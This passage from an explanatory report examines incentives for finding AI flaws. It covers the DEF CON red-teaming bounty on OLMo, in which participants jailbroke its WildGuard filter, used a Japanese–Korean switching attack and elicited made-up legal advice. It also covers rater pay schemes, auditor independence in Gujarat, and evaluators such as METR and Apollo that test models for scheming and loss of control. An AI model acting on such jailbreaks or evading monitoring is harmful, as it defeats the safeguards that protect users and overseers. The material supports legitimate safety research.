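After half a day, the organisers raised the reward for a flaw that required a change to the model card from $50 to $500. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* also announced a new $50 reward for a single prompt that produced a violation, and the judges went back over the earlier reports. The new reward brought a flood of jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them.

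| | Flaw that changes the model card | One prompt that produces a violation |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50 | Nothing |
| After half a day | $500 | $50 |
| From the end of day one | $500 | $50, but nothing for jailbreaks |

The rules in force on the first afternoon explain the flood of reports. Suppose a hacker found a way of phrasing requests that got past the filter on ten subjects. Ten separate reports would earn $50 each, or $500 in total. One report showing that all ten had the same cause would also earn $500, but it would take much more work and the panel might reject it. The $50 reward therefore paid people to split a finding into separate reports, which are less useful to a developer than a single report of the whole finding.

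Still, McGregor and colleagues defend the small reward. They describe a security engineer who was annoyed when the panel turned down his single prompts, cheered up when it began paying $50 for them, and was annoyed again when it stopped. He then learned to build a proper case. Dustin Farley, whose winnings match the engineer's, tells the story from the other side in Farley, *Generative Red Team 2 Review*. He earned $50 seven times and $500 twice, plus a $1,000 prize for his body of work:

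$$7 \times 50 + 2 \times 500 + 1{,}000 = 2{,}350.$$

If the $7,400 includes that prize, one person took almost a third of it.

McGregor and colleagues believe that Farley would have given up without both the early payments and the later, stricter rule. They can't know this from one case, but it fits the theory that a reward helps motivation when it shows people that they are doing well. Farley got a lot of information along with his money. The judges asked him to quote the claim in the model card that his report would disprove, and to compare any failure rate the card gave with the one he had observed. He could also ask them questions in person. An open bounty with thousands of reports could hardly offer that much help.

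Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had a similar experience. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he describes showing that OLMo would give legal advice and summarise laws that did not exist. He submitted eight prompts with statistics. The panel replied that he was close to a large reward but needed 20 prompts, so he wrote 12 more, and the report won the prize for the best single submission. He says both the money and the encouragement motivated him to continue.

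Both accounts come from winners, and several members of the panel helped write the paper about the event. Nobody has published an account by someone who tried for two days and earned nothing. The 495 participants sent 200 reports, at least 11 of them from Farley, so most participants probably never sent one.

### What the panel's rule left out

The organisers hoped for more varied reports than they got. In their guide, they suggested looking for everyday uses in which OLMo might be unsafe, such as planning a scuba dive, or for groups of people whom existing tests had overlooked. They listed attacks on the filter as one of the hardest ways to win. Yet the great majority of reports attacked the filter, because the hackers knew how to do that. The Prolific workers had also favoured obvious approaches. Money did little to change people's habits in either test, while Shea-Blymyer changed approach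 after an organiser explained what the organisers were looking for.

Some omissions came from the judges' limits. Shea-Blymyer's first successful attack switched between Japanese and Korean, and he says the organisers accepted only English reports from the second day because the judges had trouble grading the others. That was reasonable for a panel short of time, but a model's safeguards may well be weaker in languages that its developers don't read. Farley had to abandon one report because he ran out of time to add up the results. The panel also sometimes struggled to agree on what counted as harm, since an answer can be dangerous or useful depending on who wants it, and a picture that is illegal in one country may be celebrated in another.

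Paying for changes in the documentation also gives a company that is spending its own money a reason to claim less in its model card, since broad claims are easy to contradict. For the event, the organisers deliberately wrote a card with claims that no model could meet, and presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses. If the card had listed the uses that OLMo was fit for and excluded all others, Shea-Blymyer's report on legal advice might have earned nothing, although the model would have behaved the same way.

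McGregor and colleagues favour listing permitted uses at least partly because the list tells people what a developer has actually tested. They also suggest that a developer that can't judge reports about a subject, such as medicine, should rule that use out and train the model to refuse it. This is good safety advice if the model does refuse. A developer that changes only the list of permitted uses avoids paying a bounty but leaves users with the same risk.

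In response to the legal-advice report, the panel added a warning to the model card, but this change in wording added little because another Allen Institute document, which the participants had not seen, already disclaimed legal advice. The reports on the filter probably helped the model more. They showed that the organisers had set up WildGuard to ask OLMo to refuse a harmful request instead of blocking the answer outright, and they identified several jailbreaks that the safety team had not accounted for.

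The organisers later found a more basic gap in the scheme, which paid entrants to contradict the model card but gave them little reason to check the standard tests it was based on. Some of those tests were faulty. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, faulty tests could give false assurance about a model, and the next event would pay people to find errors and omissions in them.

### A score or an argument?

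Software and panels fail in different ways. In the novelty experiments, the software scored roughly 30,000 replies, each within moments and by the same standard, whereas 200 reports kept the panel at DEF CON fully occupied. Participants couldn't dispute the software's scores, which kept costs down but also meant that nobody could point out a mistake. Reporters could argue with the panel, and it accepted a kind of flaw that no program had been set up to detect, but it required so much of them that a casual user who noticed something wrong would almost certainly not have bothered to report it.

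When a developer already understands a harm, an automatic score is probably the better basis for payment, because it is quick and entrants can tell how they are doing. A panel is better for finding flaws that nobody has listed. AI Village's experience supports this. Its 2023 event was a capture-the-flag contest, in which people win points for completing set challenges, and AI Village says entrants found no unknown flaws. It says entrants did find some in 2024, but that developers found the reports from both events hard to use in bulk.

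Software and the panel can also work together. Software could check that an attack works and discard exact repeats, and the panel could then decide whether several attacks share a cause and how much they matter. McGregor and colleagues had logs but no good automatic judge, and the scoring tools they supplied confused people more than they helped. The models that could do this judging have improved a great deal since 2024. Both methods still depend on someone being able to recognise a flaw, which is not always possible when raters are asked for their opinion of an answer.

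Panels raise a problem of trust that software mostly avoids. OLMo's own safety team decided whether OLMo had a flaw. AI Village tried to keep the team honest through appeals and publicity, and its *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* promised to publish every report, every appeal and every reply from the model. AI Village's *Prior Events & GRT2* also points out that a bounty has to give reasons for each refusal, whereas contest organisers owe the losers no explanation once the prizes are awarded. Publishing everything also let the reports reach far more people than OpenAI's confidentiality terms allow, although OLMo's flaws were less dangerous to publish than a method for getting help with a biological weapon.

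### Neither test had an unpaid group

Because everyone in the novelty experiments earned money and everyone at DEF CON could earn it, neither test can show whether payment weakened people's other motives for reporting flaws. The novelty result looks like crowding out, since an added incentive led to worse work, but the decline was in performance on a paid task and doesn't suggest that people cared less about safety.

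The DEF CON event was a closer test of the question, because money can't have been the main attraction for most participants. The payout averaged $15 per participant for up to two days' work. McGregor and colleagues mention that participants had another motive, because Bugcrowd, which handled the payments, gives people with a good record access to more of its programmes. The tenfold rise in the top reward might have shown how much the money mattered, but the organisers changed the rules for reports at the same time and have not published the number of reports before and after.

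Little research on red teaming has examined pay. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, and list incentives as one of 13 ways in which they differ. These incentives range from fixed fees and prize money to appeals to help make AI safe. The review did not test which works best, and money is irrelevant to the AI attackers it covered. The organizers of a future event like the one at DEF CON could compare incentives fairly cheaply. They could let a random half of the participants compete for cash and the other half only for a place on a public leaderboard, then count the flaws each half reported, including those the rules didn't cover.

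## Paying raters when no one can check the answer

The judges at DEF CON could check a hacker's report against the chat log. But when a rater says that one chatbot answer is kinder than another, or that a joke is harmful, the company usually has no correct answer to check that against, which is why it needs the rater. So companies tend to pay for what they can measure, such as speed or agreement with other raters, and either measure can leave a rater worse off for rating honestly.

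Companies use ratings to train models and to test them. In the best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two answers, and a second program (the reward model) learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score $r$. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

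so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a lead of two points means 88%. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If raters routinely approve dangerous medical advice, the chatbot learns to give more of it. In testing, raters mark a model's answers for accuracy or safety, and the company compares the totals for different versions.

Collecting several ratings of each answer helps only if the raters make different mistakes. Suppose three honest raters judge each output, each is independently right 90% of the time, and the company follows the majority. It catches 97% of harmful outputs. If one rater marks everything "safe" without reading it, the company catches 81%, because both of the others now have to notice the harm. If two raters do this, it catches none. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that the way a company collects feedback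 determines which preferences it sees.

### Paid by the clock

Most public information about raters' pay comes from raters. AWU-CWA, a union for Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, gives a median wage of $15 an hour. The two groups recruited participants through social media and worker networks, so the sample may include unusually many workers with complaints.

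Specialists can earn far more. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, which supplies expert contractors to AI companies, advertised between $10 and $150 an hour and claimed an average of $86. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed $300 an hour at one company and $24 at another for work in law, medicine and finance. But advertised rates leave out unpaid time. Two-thirds of the workers in the union's survey spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid anything when no tasks were available.

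Time limits probably matter more for honesty than the hourly rate. Of the workers surveyed, 69% had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater said they had five minutes to check a video and weren't paid for any extra time. At $15 an hour, the task pays $1.25. A rater who takes ten minutes to do it properly earns $7.50 an hour, half as much as one who rushes.

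A former contractor for the platform Outlier described a harsher rule. Workers had two hours to make a model misbehave, and those who failed earned nothing. This gives workers who are running out of time a reason to pass off a borderline answer as misbehaviour.

Google's raters describe similar pressure. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. Generalist raters there started at $16 an hour. One said the company cut her time for checking and rating about 500 words from 30 minutes to 15, which made her doubt the quality of her work. Another said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". In December 2024, Google told contractors to stop skipping questions outside their expertise and instead rate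 the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

Google said the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, poor ratings would harm its tests more than its training.

The threat of losing the job backs up the time limits. In the union's survey, 31% of workers had been suspended, nearly always without pay, and only 14% thought their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A contractor quoted by Longreads (2026) lost access to the work, the chat channel and the documents with "No message. No warning. No explanation." Contractors who trained AI for Uber also reported dismissals without a reason, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. People who don't know what will get them dismissed have good reason not to draw attention to themselves by raising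 an unusual safety concern.

### Concerns that don't fit the form

A rating form covers the problems its designers thought of. A rater who notices something else needs another way to report it, and many raters find it hard to raise even routine matters. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that, in 137 interviews with data workers in Europe, researchers heard that platforms make it almost impossible to complain or discuss decisions.

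Raters can't always consult one another either. A GlobalLogic team leader told Fortune (2025) that the company had introduced a policy on internal "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay. According to HR Grapevine (2025), workers said the company had banned the use of these channels, which remote staff relied on for social contact. A rater who sees a chatbot give a strange answer about medicine would naturally ask colleagues in such a channel whether they had seen it too.

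Some raters have taken their concerns outside the company. In May 2023 a rater employed by Appen, another Google contractor, wrote to the US Congress that the pace of the work would make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous". Appen dismissed a group of raters and later reinstated them, which Myers West of the AI Now Institute linked to a wider pattern of technology companies retaliating swiftly against workers who organise over pay or ethics. Confidentiality agreements are common in this work, and the special protections in California's SB 53 don't cover contract raters.

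Most of these disputes were about pay and conditions. They show that raters can see speaking up as risky, but not how many safety warnings raters have withheld. A company could get a rough idea by adding an optional box for other concerns to a random half of its forms and paying raters for the time they spend on it.

### Why an agreement bonus can punish honesty

Companies often give the same item to several raters and treat disagreement as a sign of poor work. At GlobalLogic, raters whose answers differed met to settle on one. One rater said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". An Outlier contractor with business expertise described losing marks when a non-expert disagreed. Managers told contractors to raise their average score by doing more tasks, because appeals took too much work.

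A bonus for agreement can cause trouble even if nobody bullies anyone. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's outputs are harmful and each rater judges correctly 90% of the time. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82.$$

Now suppose one of them answers "safe" every time. The honest partner says "safe" about 90% of the safe outputs and 10% of the harmful ones, so the two agree at a rate of

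$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86.$$

If the company pays 10 cents for each agreement, the results over 1,000 outputs look like this.

| | Agreement | Bonus | Harmful outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rater | 82% | $82 | 45 of 50 |
| Always "safe" | 86% | $86 | 0 of 50 |

The rater who reads nothing earns more and finishes sooner.

Paying for agreement can also push conscientious raters to misreport. Two honest raters both flag an output 5% of the time, and each flags 14% of outputs overall, many of them by mistake because safe outputs are so common. A rater who judges an output harmful can expect the partner to flag it only 0.05/0.14, or 36%, of the time, so calling it safe would produce agreement 64% of the time. If both raters work this out, they call everything safe and agree on every item, and the company may mistake their agreement for excellent work.

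### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Economists and computer scientists have designed payments that remove this advantage. Peer prediction pays people based on how their answers compare statistically with other people's. It relies on the idea that honest and informative answers better predict what others will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses the same idea to score AI models' answers.

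The simplest repair is to subtract the agreement that two raters would reach on unrelated items. If one honest rater judges one output and another judges a different one, they still agree whenever both happen to say "safe" or both happen to say "harmful":

$$0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76.$$

Honest rating then scores $0.82 - 0.76 = 0.06$. A rater who always says "safe" agrees with an honest partner 86% of the time, whether they rate the same output or different ones, and so scores 0. Answering at random also scores 0.

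The repair also changes what a rater gains by flagging an output. A rater who thinks an output is harmful can expect $0.36 - 0.14 = 0.22$ for saying so and $0.64 - 0.86 = -0.22$ for calling it safe. The rare answer earns more because raters are less likely to match on it by chance.

This works only if raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose half of the outputs are long and every rater, without coordinating, habitually calls long outputs harmful. They agree on every shared output and on half of the unrelated ones, so each scores 0.50, more than eight times the reward for honesty. But if length is unrelated to harm, a rater who does this alone scores 0 against an honest partner.

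The method also needs many items, because luck has too much effect on a score based on only a few. Suppose a computer checks one shared output and one unrelated pair at a time. A rater scores 1 for agreeing only on the shared output, −1 for agreeing only on the unrelated pair, and 0 otherwise. An honest rater scores −1 in 13.7% of checks, compared with 12.0% for a rater who always says "safe". The honest rater still has the higher average and pulls ahead over hundreds of checks. But a company that suspended people after a single negative score would suspend honest raters more often than those who always say "safe".

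Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, examine this gap between the average score and the actual payment. They propose a stronger guarantee, that an honest rater is at least as likely to reach any given score as a rater using any other strategy. Honesty would then earn a rater at least as much on average as any other strategy under any rule that rewards higher scores, including a bonus for reaching a threshold. They found that no existing method gives this guarantee without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for judgements with two possible answers. The guarantee matters because AI companies and their contractors don't usually pay in smooth proportion to a score, and they suspend people who score below a cutoff.

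### Predicting other people's answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, can reward honesty on a single question. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. The serum pays for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 10% of raters will call an output harmful, and 20% do. The answers score

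$$\ln\frac{0.20}{0.10} \approx 0.69 \quad\text{for "harmful"}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.80}{0.90} \approx -0.12 \quad\text{for "safe"},$$

so the minority does better than the majority. The method works because people tend to treat their own view as evidence about other people's. Someone who sees harm expects more others to see it than the rest of the group does, and so expects "harmful" to be surprisingly common.

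The guarantee holds only for a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how common each answer is. The method also doubles the number of questions. Few raters with five minutes per task will work through the logarithms, so they would have to take the company's word that honesty pays.

Comparisons between answers need a different design, because there are too many possible pairs for several people to judge each one. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a method in which each rater judges only one pair. Suppose a rater says answer A is better than answer B. The method finds one person who compared B with a third answer, C, and another who compared A with C. The rater gains a point if C beat B and loses a point if C beat A. If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. If C beats B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time, a rater who honestly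 picks A gains 0.20 points on average, and one who lies and picks B loses 0.20.

The proof assumes that if raters usually prefer answer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. That could fail if raters put helpfulness first for some pairs and caution first for others. The method also can't distinguish a shared preference for better answers from a shared preference for longer ones. Chen and colleagues tested their ideas on two existing datasets, which can't show how raters would behave if their wages depended on the method.

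Another approach is to use unpaid people and check how good their judgement is. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests showing a chatbot's users answers from two models, one known to be better than the other, and giving more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. However, a company can use this method for safety only if it already knows which model is safer, which may not be the model that is better overall.

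Raters may also exaggerate to steer a model toward the behavior they prefer. The survey of reinforcement learning in economics describes methods that remove the reason to exaggerate but make the final model somewhat worse. None of these payment rules can make a rater mention a danger that the form doesn't ask about.

### What bonuses did in experiments

Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared 14 incentive schemes, some social and some financial, in a 2011 experiment on online workers analysing written content. The schemes that improved accuracy combined money with a reason to think about what other workers would say. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that four of the schemes tied pay to performance, but with a bonus of only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. Of those four, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers made a significant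 difference.

That result is compatible with the example of the harmful outputs. Trying to match the majority works reasonably well when most workers can find the right answer, but much less well for finding the one output in 20 that is harmful.

Ho and colleagues then tested larger bonuses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers earned 50 cents for a task, and some could earn another dollar for doing it well.

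| Task | Workers | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos in an article | 1,000 | Yes | 1.3 more typos found |
| Spotting differences between pictures | 800 invited | Yes | More correct answers |
| Copying handwriting | 220 | No | Little or none |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No | None detected |

The bonus helped only where extra effort improved the work. Workers who transcribed accented speech got about three-quarters of the words right with or without a bonus, probably because they couldn't make out the rest however hard they tried.

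Checking the facts in a chatbot's answer is more like finding typos, because a rater who spends longer will find more mistakes. Deciding whether a joke is cruel may be more like the transcription. But a bonus can't get raters to work longer than the timer allows, so a company that wants better fact-checking might do better to restore the missing 15 minutes.

In the proofreading task, giving everyone the extra dollar improved the work about as much as making it conditional, but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. A 5-cent bonus did little or nothing. Asking workers to find every typo that others had found produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some gave up.

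Fear of rejection also made people work harder. When Ho and colleagues promised to pay anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos than those who weren't promised payment. Companies may therefore get better work by threatening to reject bad work, at least on tasks where workers can tell what good work is, but most of the raters in the union's survey couldn't tell.

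Other trials suggest that money affects speed and volume more reliably than care. Yin, Chen and Sun found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort, although they didn't test a group without a bonus. In a large experiment in *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, performance pay strongly increased the quantity of work. Telling workers in advance that they were expected to do well cut their output by 5% and didn't improve its quality. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with paid workers on a difficult task and found that a payer could use financial incentives to trade quality for speed.

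### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

Someone who is paid by the task can now finish faster by asking an AI model for the answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers they believed AI had written. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who may be better at spotting them. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to answer the survey.

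The 44% is a share of researchers, not workers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used AI to write text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used it to answer open-ended questions. AI tools have improved a great deal since the 2023 estimate.

All these figures concern written answers, and it is harder to catch someone who uses AI to rate. The researchers mostly noticed a machine-like style, suspiciously fluent prose or nearly identical text from several workers, but a rating of 4 out of 5 contains no prose to examine. The remaining ways to catch raters are surveillance and checking for unusual speed, which could also mean that the rater is guessing. According to Futurism, Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, and its spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some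 of them using AI to rate AI outputs, without saying how many.

A bonus for agreeing with experts may encourage raters to paste their tasks into an AI model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 online workers each label 20 texts from published social-science studies. The workers agreed with the original human coders less often than AI models did. A worker who used a model might therefore have earned a larger bonus for matching the experts than one who read the texts.

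Peer prediction doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two raters use the same model, which gives them identical answers and flags 14% of outputs. Each scores $1 - 0.76 = 0.24$, four times the reward for honest reading. The company is then paying two people for one model's opinion, which it could get more cheaply by asking the model directly. It hires people partly to catch mistakes that models don't recognise, and these raters will miss them too.

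### Low effort, conformity and lost interest

Bad ratings can come from people who don't try, who change their answers to match others, or who have stopped caring about the work. The evidence is strongest for low effort. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked online workers to judge whether "they" referred to one person or several, and had to discard the work of 23 out of 41 because of inattention and poor quality. That raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that annotators will save effort by answering at random if nobody monitors them. The experiments on lying for money suggest that many people would behave better than that, but a rater with a five-minute limit can give a wrong answer without lying.

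Workers also sometimes put in little effort because their target times are too short. In the union's survey, more than 60% of workers with target times had skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. Paying them more per task wouldn't give them more time to read.

The evidence for conformity comes mainly from raters' own accounts and the arithmetic of agreement bonuses. GlobalLogic could test for it fairly easily if it kept the answers its raters submitted before they met to settle their differences. It could ask outside experts to judge a sample of the disputed items and see how often the meetings replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Casilli, a sociologist Bansal interviewed, said such meetings can improve accuracy but that confident or highly motivated people may sway the result.

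There is much less evidence that payment itself weakens raters' wish to do the job well. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered fewer IQ questions correctly for a very small bonus than for none. Ho and colleagues' own 5-cent bonus had no such clear effect, but their workers were already earning a wage, so any damage from being paid at all would have come before the bonus was offered.

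The raters who spoke to Bansal had become disillusioned, but they blamed deadlines, isolation and a product they thought unsafe, not the fact of being paid. One had enjoyed helping the chatbot sound more human until her deadlines tightened. In the union's interviews, a former victims' advocate described always signing up for the most disturbing material because "someone has to train the bot". Others at the same contractor complained about the pay.

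## Auditors paid by the firms they inspect, and AI evaluators

Bug hunters, red teamers and raters work for a company that has some reason to want the truth about its models, while auditors often work for clients who would rather not hear about problems. In many industries a company hires and pays the firm that checks whether it obeys the rules, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose a client. AI developers have begun inviting outside evaluators to assess how dangerous their models are, and most of these evaluators depend on the developer for money or access. The best evidence on how to keep auditors and evaluators honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

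### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and water. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, but the regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it barely looked at them.

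Audit prices suggest the regulator was right. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. At these prices, some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. The study covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit an audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new system and kept 240 in the old one.

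Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000.

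Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of plants in both groups. The table covers eight pollutants and uses the researchers' regression estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Re-check readings within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

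The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors under the old system put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and only 7% above it. The re-checks found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. If plants had been controlling their emissions just well enough to comply, the re-checks would have shown the same cluster. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that showed the plant complying without looking too good to be true. Under the new system they still put 39% of plants in the band, compared with 14% in the re-checks, so some auditors probably kept inventing numbers.

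Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the new system than at one in the old system. The difference therefore can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The fall was mostly in water pollution and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

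Honest audits changed the behaviour of the plants with the highest readings because those plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

### Which parts of the package mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The three measures probably depended on one another. If plants had kept the right to choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still have won more work, even with a fixed fee. Without re-checks, an assigned auditor could have taken the fee and made up the numbers.

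The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus came a year later. At the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after falling throughout the first year. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but because the researchers did not introduce it at random, the estimate assumes that the earlier trends would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. Under the bonus, an auditor with ten plants who slipped from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter would have lost 175,000 rupees, or about $3,500.

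There is weaker evidence that re-checks helped by themselves. Auditors working under the old system did not expect any, but those who had recently had one reported more accurately afterwards. A re-check rate of 20% is also more of a threat than it sounds. If an auditor falsifies readings at ten plants and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one gets caught in the sample is

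$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked. The average fee was 21,000 rupees higher under the new system, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been inventing readings would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more to take real ones. An auditor who cared only about profit and didn't fear re-checks would have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

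### A different failure from crowding out

Afghan school employees reported fewer absent colleagues when Fiorin offered them money for reporting. But in Gujarat, the auditors' fee nearly doubled and their reports became more truthful. If payment had been eroding the auditors' sense of duty, a larger payment should not have made them more truthful.

What spoiled the old audits was that the person paying preferred a particular answer and could act on the preference. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $300 a year from a plant and expects to keep it for two more years if the owner is happy. If reporting a violation means a 70% chance of losing the plant, honesty costs the auditor

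$$0.7 \times 2 \times 300 = 420$$

dollars, which is more than the profit on this year's audit. With random assignment, this year's report has no effect on next year's work, and the cost drops to zero.

An auditor with a strong conscience might pay the $420. But the plant would then hire somebody else, so even if most auditors were honest at first, they would steadily lose clients to dishonest ones. The remedies for crowding out, letting auditors work for free or give the fee to charity, wouldn't prevent this because the plant would still choose the next auditor.

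A bug hunter is paid for reporting problems and so is tempted to exaggerate them, as the curl maintainers found, while an auditor whom the client can replace is tempted to play them down. A red teamer on contract may feel some of the auditor's pressure, since the developer who pays for the testing also decides whether to hire them again.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could escape their developers' control. It says on its website that donations fund its work, and that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of leading ones. It does use "significant free tokens" from the companies, which let it run their models without paying. METR also says, on its page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, that it takes no compensation for its evaluations.

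METR used to be less strict about donations. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She listed this and the free access to models as examples of METR's conflicting incentives.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (pursuing hidden goals by deceiving people), takes nearly the opposite position. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, at least until the field develops something better. It refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and it refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it. Apollo has also received charitable funding, including a $2,178,700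 grant recommended by Open Philanthropy. It has announced that it is becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

Apollo's rule against payment by result addresses only part of the problem seen in Gujarat. Plants there could press auditors for a clean report without tying the fee to it, because they could hire someone else the following year, and an AI developer can replace Apollo in the same way.

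The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so taxpayers fund it and it doesn't need fees from developers. It also helps fund METR, which has a small contract with the European AI Office. Public funding for evaluators that developers don't pay is already a small version of Gujarat's central pool.

But auditors in the Gujarat pool were also randomly assigned to firms, and AI evaluators have no similar system. METR lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. The developer of a closed model decides who can test it before release. It can therefore punish an evaluator by denying it future access, even if it has never paid that evaluator.

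Personal ties can also make it harder to be blunt. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR isn't meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. As evidence, Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards of financial auditing.

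METR partly agrees about the pressure. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It acknowledged that its relationships with the companies had affected judgement calls, disputes over redactions and some unflattering claims. An auditor in Gujarat would have had no reason to admit this, but an evaluator that discloses a bias may still be unable to remove it.

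### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Despite these pressures, METR has repeatedly published judgements unfavourable to Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research and development in a catastrophic way. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

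The next report, from August, covered the risk of misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer never intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

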